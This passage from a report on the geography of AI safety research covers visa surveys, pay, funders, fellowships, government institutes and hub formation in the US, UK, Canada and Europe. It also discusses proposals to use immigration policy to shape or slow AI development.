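Germany's visa figure was also between 10 and 18 percent. The three most popular countries had the most complaints about visas, in the same order.

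A Californian laboratory that tries to hire ten foreigners and loses three of them to visa problems will complain about immigration rules, while a laboratory that gets no foreign applicants has no reason to, however strict its local rules are. Zwetsloot and colleagues accept that low demand for foreign researchers could explain some of the low figures, and their data can't separate the effect of low demand from that of better immigration rules.

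The respondents also chose several other factors more often than immigration. A country's professional opportunities and environment mattered to 91 percent of them, lifestyle and culture to 79 percent, political climate to 66 percent, and personal relations to 60 percent. Ease of immigration to the destination mattered to 47 percent, and immigration difficulties where they lived mattered to 24 percent. Respondents could choose as many factors as they liked, so the percentages don't measure how much each factor mattered to them.

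Visas mattered more to researchers who weren't citizens. The survey didn't ask about citizenship, so Zwetsloot and colleagues treated anyone living outside the country of their first degree as a foreigner. Among these presumed foreigners, 40 percent of those in the US said that current immigration difficulties affected their thinking about moving, compared with 31 percent in Canada, 21 percent in the UK and 14 percent in Switzerland.

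In an earlier survey of people with AI doctorates from American universities, 58 percent of those who had left the US called job opportunities highly relevant to their decision, and 57 percent said the same of family and friends. For the US immigration system, the figure was 33 percent.

The national samples are small. Only 22 respondents lived in Canada, so 29 percent is about six people. The answers also predate the US$100,000 H-1B fee and the end of free movement for EU citizens to Britain. The ranking of destinations may have changed since, but the finding about professional opportunities fits the later moves to Montreal, Zurich and London quite well.

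### Frontier companies

Most of the companies that build the most capable AI models are American. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the US in 2025, 30 from China, and one each from the UK, Canada and France. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the web version of the chapter containing those counts, gives 59 for the US and 35 for China.

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). They also funded 1,953 new AI companies there, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Only a tiny part of this money pays for safety research, but the investment also pays for the models that safety researchers want to study.

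Researchers inside an AI company have access that outsiders rarely get. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Outsiders can often query a model through a paid interface, but they usually can't see how its behaviour changed during training, so someone who wants to study that in the newest systems has good reason to join Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Researchers elsewhere can examine models whose developers publish all the parameters, and a group in Zurich with enough computing power can do this as well as one in Berkeley.

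AI companies explain well why the Bay Area is a hub, and they help to explain why London is one, since DeepMind started there in 2010. But a city seems to need more than a company that builds large models. Paris has Mistral but nothing like London's safety community. China has far more notable models than the UK but far fewer people on McAleese's list, even if that list misses many Chinese groups.

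An AI safety hub also needs more than a supply of AI researchers. Switzerland had 110.5 AI researchers and developers per 100,000 inhabitants in 2025, compared with 49.6 in the UK, according to GGBA, an agency that promotes western Switzerland to investors. The UK has about 3.4 times as many in total, but 21 times as many safety workers on McAleese's list. Most of the difference between those ratios would remain even if the list omitted several Swiss groups.

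### Pay

Pay is a bigger advantage for California than for London. Anthropic has advertised research posts in San Francisco with base salaries above $300,000. Another American employer offered $170,000 to $220,000 for a research post advertised on a job board used by safety researchers. The UK AI Security Institute has offered technical staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000. A postdoc on Germany's public pay scale earns about €60,000.

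These advertised salaries are for quite different jobs and do not account for tax, rent or company shares, which can be worth more than the salary. Still, an engineer who moves from a large company in San Francisco to a university in Munich should expect a very large pay cut.

Pay does not seem to be the main reason researchers gather in these hubs. London is the second hub even though its government institute pays much less than the American companies and Zurich is known for high salaries. Many safety researchers have also turned down the best-paid work available to them. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that most former fellows still in the field worked for nonprofits. Pay probably has more effect on whether people stay at American companies than on which city a nonprofit researcher chooses.

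### Funders

American funding is very important to safety research. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 safety papers accepted at the main machine-learning conferences since 2019, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most acknowledged philanthropic funder.

In the field's early years, organizations seem to have moved to be near donors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest safety organizations, started in Georgia and moved to the Bay Area. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of, moved there from New York.

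An organization has less need to be near its funders now. LawZero, based in Montreal, raised American money, and Open Philanthropy supported Pivotal in Switzerland before Pivotal moved to London. A funder can send a grant abroad in a few days. Being nearby may still help a founder unknown to funders, since a grantmaker who has met someone at a Berkeley workshop will find it easier to judge their two-page proposal. That could matter to **C**, the independent researcher living on a grant.

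### Training programmes and the jobs that follow

Many people enter safety research through a fellowship lasting a few months, and most of the larger fellowships are in the US and the UK. Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes. About three-quarters had been through MATS, GovAI, ERA or Pivotal, which run mainly in the Bay Area, London, Oxford and Cambridge. Another 62 had been through Talos, which prepares people for policy work in the EU.

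About 80 percent of the former fellows Clay studied still worked in AI safety. He calls this figure a rough indication, because he had no formal definition of safety work and relied partly on AI tools to sort the profiles. People who left the field may also be less likely to list a safety fellowship on LinkedIn.

MATS is the largest of the nine. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* says that 446 fellows had taken part over four years, and that the summer programme would run in Berkeley, in London or remotely, depending on the mentor. According to *Apply to MATS 9.0*, more than 200 former participants worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and other organizations. All eight named employers are headquartered in the US or UK.

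Some of this reflects selection. MATS made about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme, and many of the successful applicants would have had good prospects without it. But former fellows also value the contacts. In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, 32 credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with providing professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. The survey was voluntary, and successful people were probably keener to answer.

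People tend to find jobs near their programme through the connections they make there. A fellow in London meets people from London organizations, some of whom are hiring, and can take a job there without moving again if their visa allows it.

A fellowship doesn't guarantee a job or solve a visa problem. Five months after one group of MATS fellows finished in 2024, a third were doing independent research, according to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. Most had hoped to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone doing so. A foreigner doing independent research in Berkeley is in C's position. For autumn 2026, MATS advertised immigration support for its Berkeley office. That may help someone attend for ten weeks, but it doesn't give them the right to stay afterwards.

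### Government institutes

The British government has directly created far more AI safety jobs than the American government. McAleese estimates that the UK AI Security Institute has 75 full-time staff across technical and policy work, more than a quarter of the British total. The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has 10. The UK institute is London's largest safety employer, so closing it would affect London far more than closing the US center would affect the Bay Area.

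The British institute's adverts have said that it may be able to hire people of any nationality, but candidates need permission to work in the UK and security clearance, which can be slow or impossible for some. Foreign researchers have less chance of a job at the EU AI Office or at the Canadian institute, which spends much of its money on grants.

When the UK's AI Safety Institute opened in 2023, Britain already had many safety researchers. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had opened in 2005, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which now has about 40 staff, began there. The new institute could therefore hire quickly from people who already lived nearby. Canada is trying something similar in Montreal, where there are fewer safety researchers to recruit.

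### Working near colleagues

Someone who already lives in a hub can change jobs without moving, and an employer there can find a replacement without paying for a relocation. Small organizations depend on being in a hub more than large ones, because a company with thousands of staff can provide its own lawyers, lunches and seminars, while a three-person nonprofit gets many of these from a shared office.

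*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* says that most of the field's talent is concentrated in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, and that many jobs require people to move to one of these hubs or strongly favour those who will. The Center on Long-Term Risk and Pivotal both gave nearby researchers as a main reason for moving to London. This is good evidence because both were giving up an established base elsewhere.

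An independent safety researcher from Canada, who was living on grants, wrote on an online forum about wanting to settle somewhere for several years. The US and the UK both have special visas for Canadians, but the American one required a job. The British one would have let the researcher live in London for two years without a regular job, but they would then have needed one to stay, which they called a gamble.

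They asked whether any organization sponsored visas for independent researchers. The only suggestion they reported was to try a university. They were content to stay in Canada and work remotely, but said they would probably move to a Canadian city with a couple of other safety researchers.

This person had all the rights that C lacks in Canada. They could live there indefinitely and take any job or live on a grant, but they still looked into leaving. An open work permit would put C in roughly the same position for a few years, so C might also look for a way to get to London.

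Remote work makes distance matter less, but it works best for people who already have collaborators, because someone new to the field can join a video call only if somebody thinks to invite them.

### Is American dominance weakening?

Stanford's migration figures are the strongest sign of a decline. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US fell by 89 percent from 2017 to 2025, and by 80 percent in the last year of that period. These figures imply a fall of about 45 percent from 2017 to 2024.

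These figures are based on net flows, meaning arrivals minus departures, so some of the drop could be due to more people leaving. On this measure, the US was still gaining researchers in 2025, but more slowly than at any time in over a decade. It remained home to more AI talent than any other country.

American policy could well make this worse. Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, cites estimates that about 72 percent of elite AI researchers have a first degree from outside the US. It also quotes David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, as saying that nobody on the AI team would work on immigration.

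It is unclear whether AI researchers who no longer go to the US are going to Canada or Germany instead. According to ThePrint, Stanford's index recorded net outflows of AI talent from both countries in 2025 (-7.1 for Canada and -2.4 for Germany). India's outflow was larger, at -16.9, but the index describes India as becoming a country that absorbs talent. Some researchers who would once have moved to the US may now be staying in India.

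The evidence that safety research is shifting away from the US and the UK is mixed. American output of safety articles grew by 66 percent from 2019 to 2024, the slowest rate among ETO's ten leading countries, partly because the US started from a much higher base. LawZero's new funding could make Montreal a significant source of safety jobs, and Mila has been the main organization behind 46 safety papers at the large conferences since 2019, close to MATS's 48. Mila's true total is probably lower, because the classification credited it with papers that its members had only mentored or co-authored.

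Some of the British growth is moving to California. Apollo Research, which started in London, now also advertises jobs in San Francisco. The migration figures all describe AI researchers in general, not safety researchers specifically. If the US becomes harder to enter, safety researchers may well choose London before Montreal or Zurich, because London has more employers in their field.

### Should the field spread out?

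*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* proposes shared offices in more cities, mainly because they would help people in the middle of their careers. A recent graduate can move to Berkeley for a job that may last a year, but an experienced engineer with a mortgage and two children often can't. A local office would let the engineer meet safety researchers, work remotely for an organization elsewhere or start a new one.

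The proposal also warns that groupthink is a risk if everyone lives in the same place. The British and Californian communities already have different priorities, and the proposal argues that their debates have improved the work of both. This is plausible but hard to test, because the two groups also have different employers and governments.

Visa rules are another reason to build hubs elsewhere, though the proposal doesn't discuss it. Nearly four-fifths of the technical jobs are in the US and the UK, so a new fee or salary threshold in either country can remove a large share of the openings for foreign researchers. More employers in Canada and Europe would give those researchers other places to work. The proposal lists Montreal among the cities with plenty of technology workers but no safety hub.

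The first argument for staying concentrated in the US and the UK is that the people able to run a new office well could usually do something more valuable with their time. An office also needs people who would use it, and they may not appear until it exists. The proposal also acknowledges that new hubs could do harm by drawing researchers away from places where they would be more productive.

Whether a new office is worth opening probably depends on who would use it. An office in Montreal that persuaded ten people to leave London could easily be a loss for the field, but ten people who could never have got a British visa would give up very little by working there. LawZero's growth makes Montreal a better candidate than most cities, because an office there would no longer depend entirely on independent researchers.

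### Using immigration to slow AI down

Some people worried about AI want researchers to go elsewhere because they think AI is advancing too fast and that keeping skilled people away from the leading companies would slow it down. The bluntest proposal, made on an online forum, was to end or restrict American programmes for skilled immigrants.

A participant in the same discussion had looked into a subtler version, in which countries other than the US and UK would admit more Chinese scientists and engineers. This might slow AI in China without speeding it up in America. A suitable country needed an AI industry large enough to attract people, but small enough that their arrival wouldn't defeat the purpose. It also had to welcome Chinese immigrants and have immigration rules that campaigners could realistically change. Canada, Switzerland, France, Australia and Singapore looked plausible.

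The participant was concerned that the plan might also attract people who would otherwise have gone to the US. Someone who mainly wants AI to advance more slowly everywhere would welcome that, but someone who mainly wants the US to stay ahead of China would not.

Other participants raised practical objections. Visa officers would struggle to define AI work, since economists use statistical methods that also count as machine learning. Restrictions would also keep out safety researchers. One participant said that many people they considered especially important to the field had already been "kicked out of Berkeley due to visa issues". The participant named no one, so the claim can't be checked, but it suggests that more researchers leave because of visas than public announcements indicate.

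Companies can also hire the same people abroad, as one participant pointed out, citing Glennon's research on the H-1B. An engineer hired in Toronto instead of California can still work for Google. Offering visas also doesn't necessarily move many people, as Canada found with its 2023 permit for H-1B holders.

Some people want to bring more AI talent to the US. One proposal combined more visas for skilled workers, particularly from China, with stricter background checks. If nearly all advanced AI development were in one country, that country's government could slow it down without other countries' agreement. *Strategic High Skill Immigration* explains that this agreement would be hard to get because AI changes faster than policy does and each government would be tempted to cheat.

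That plan depends on an American government that would use its power to slow development, and in September 2026 President Trump said the US was not going to put on the brakes. The plan to send talent elsewhere would weaken itself if it worked, because companies would expand in Montreal or Zurich to hire the AI engineers who moved there, and development would slow less as the new hub grew.
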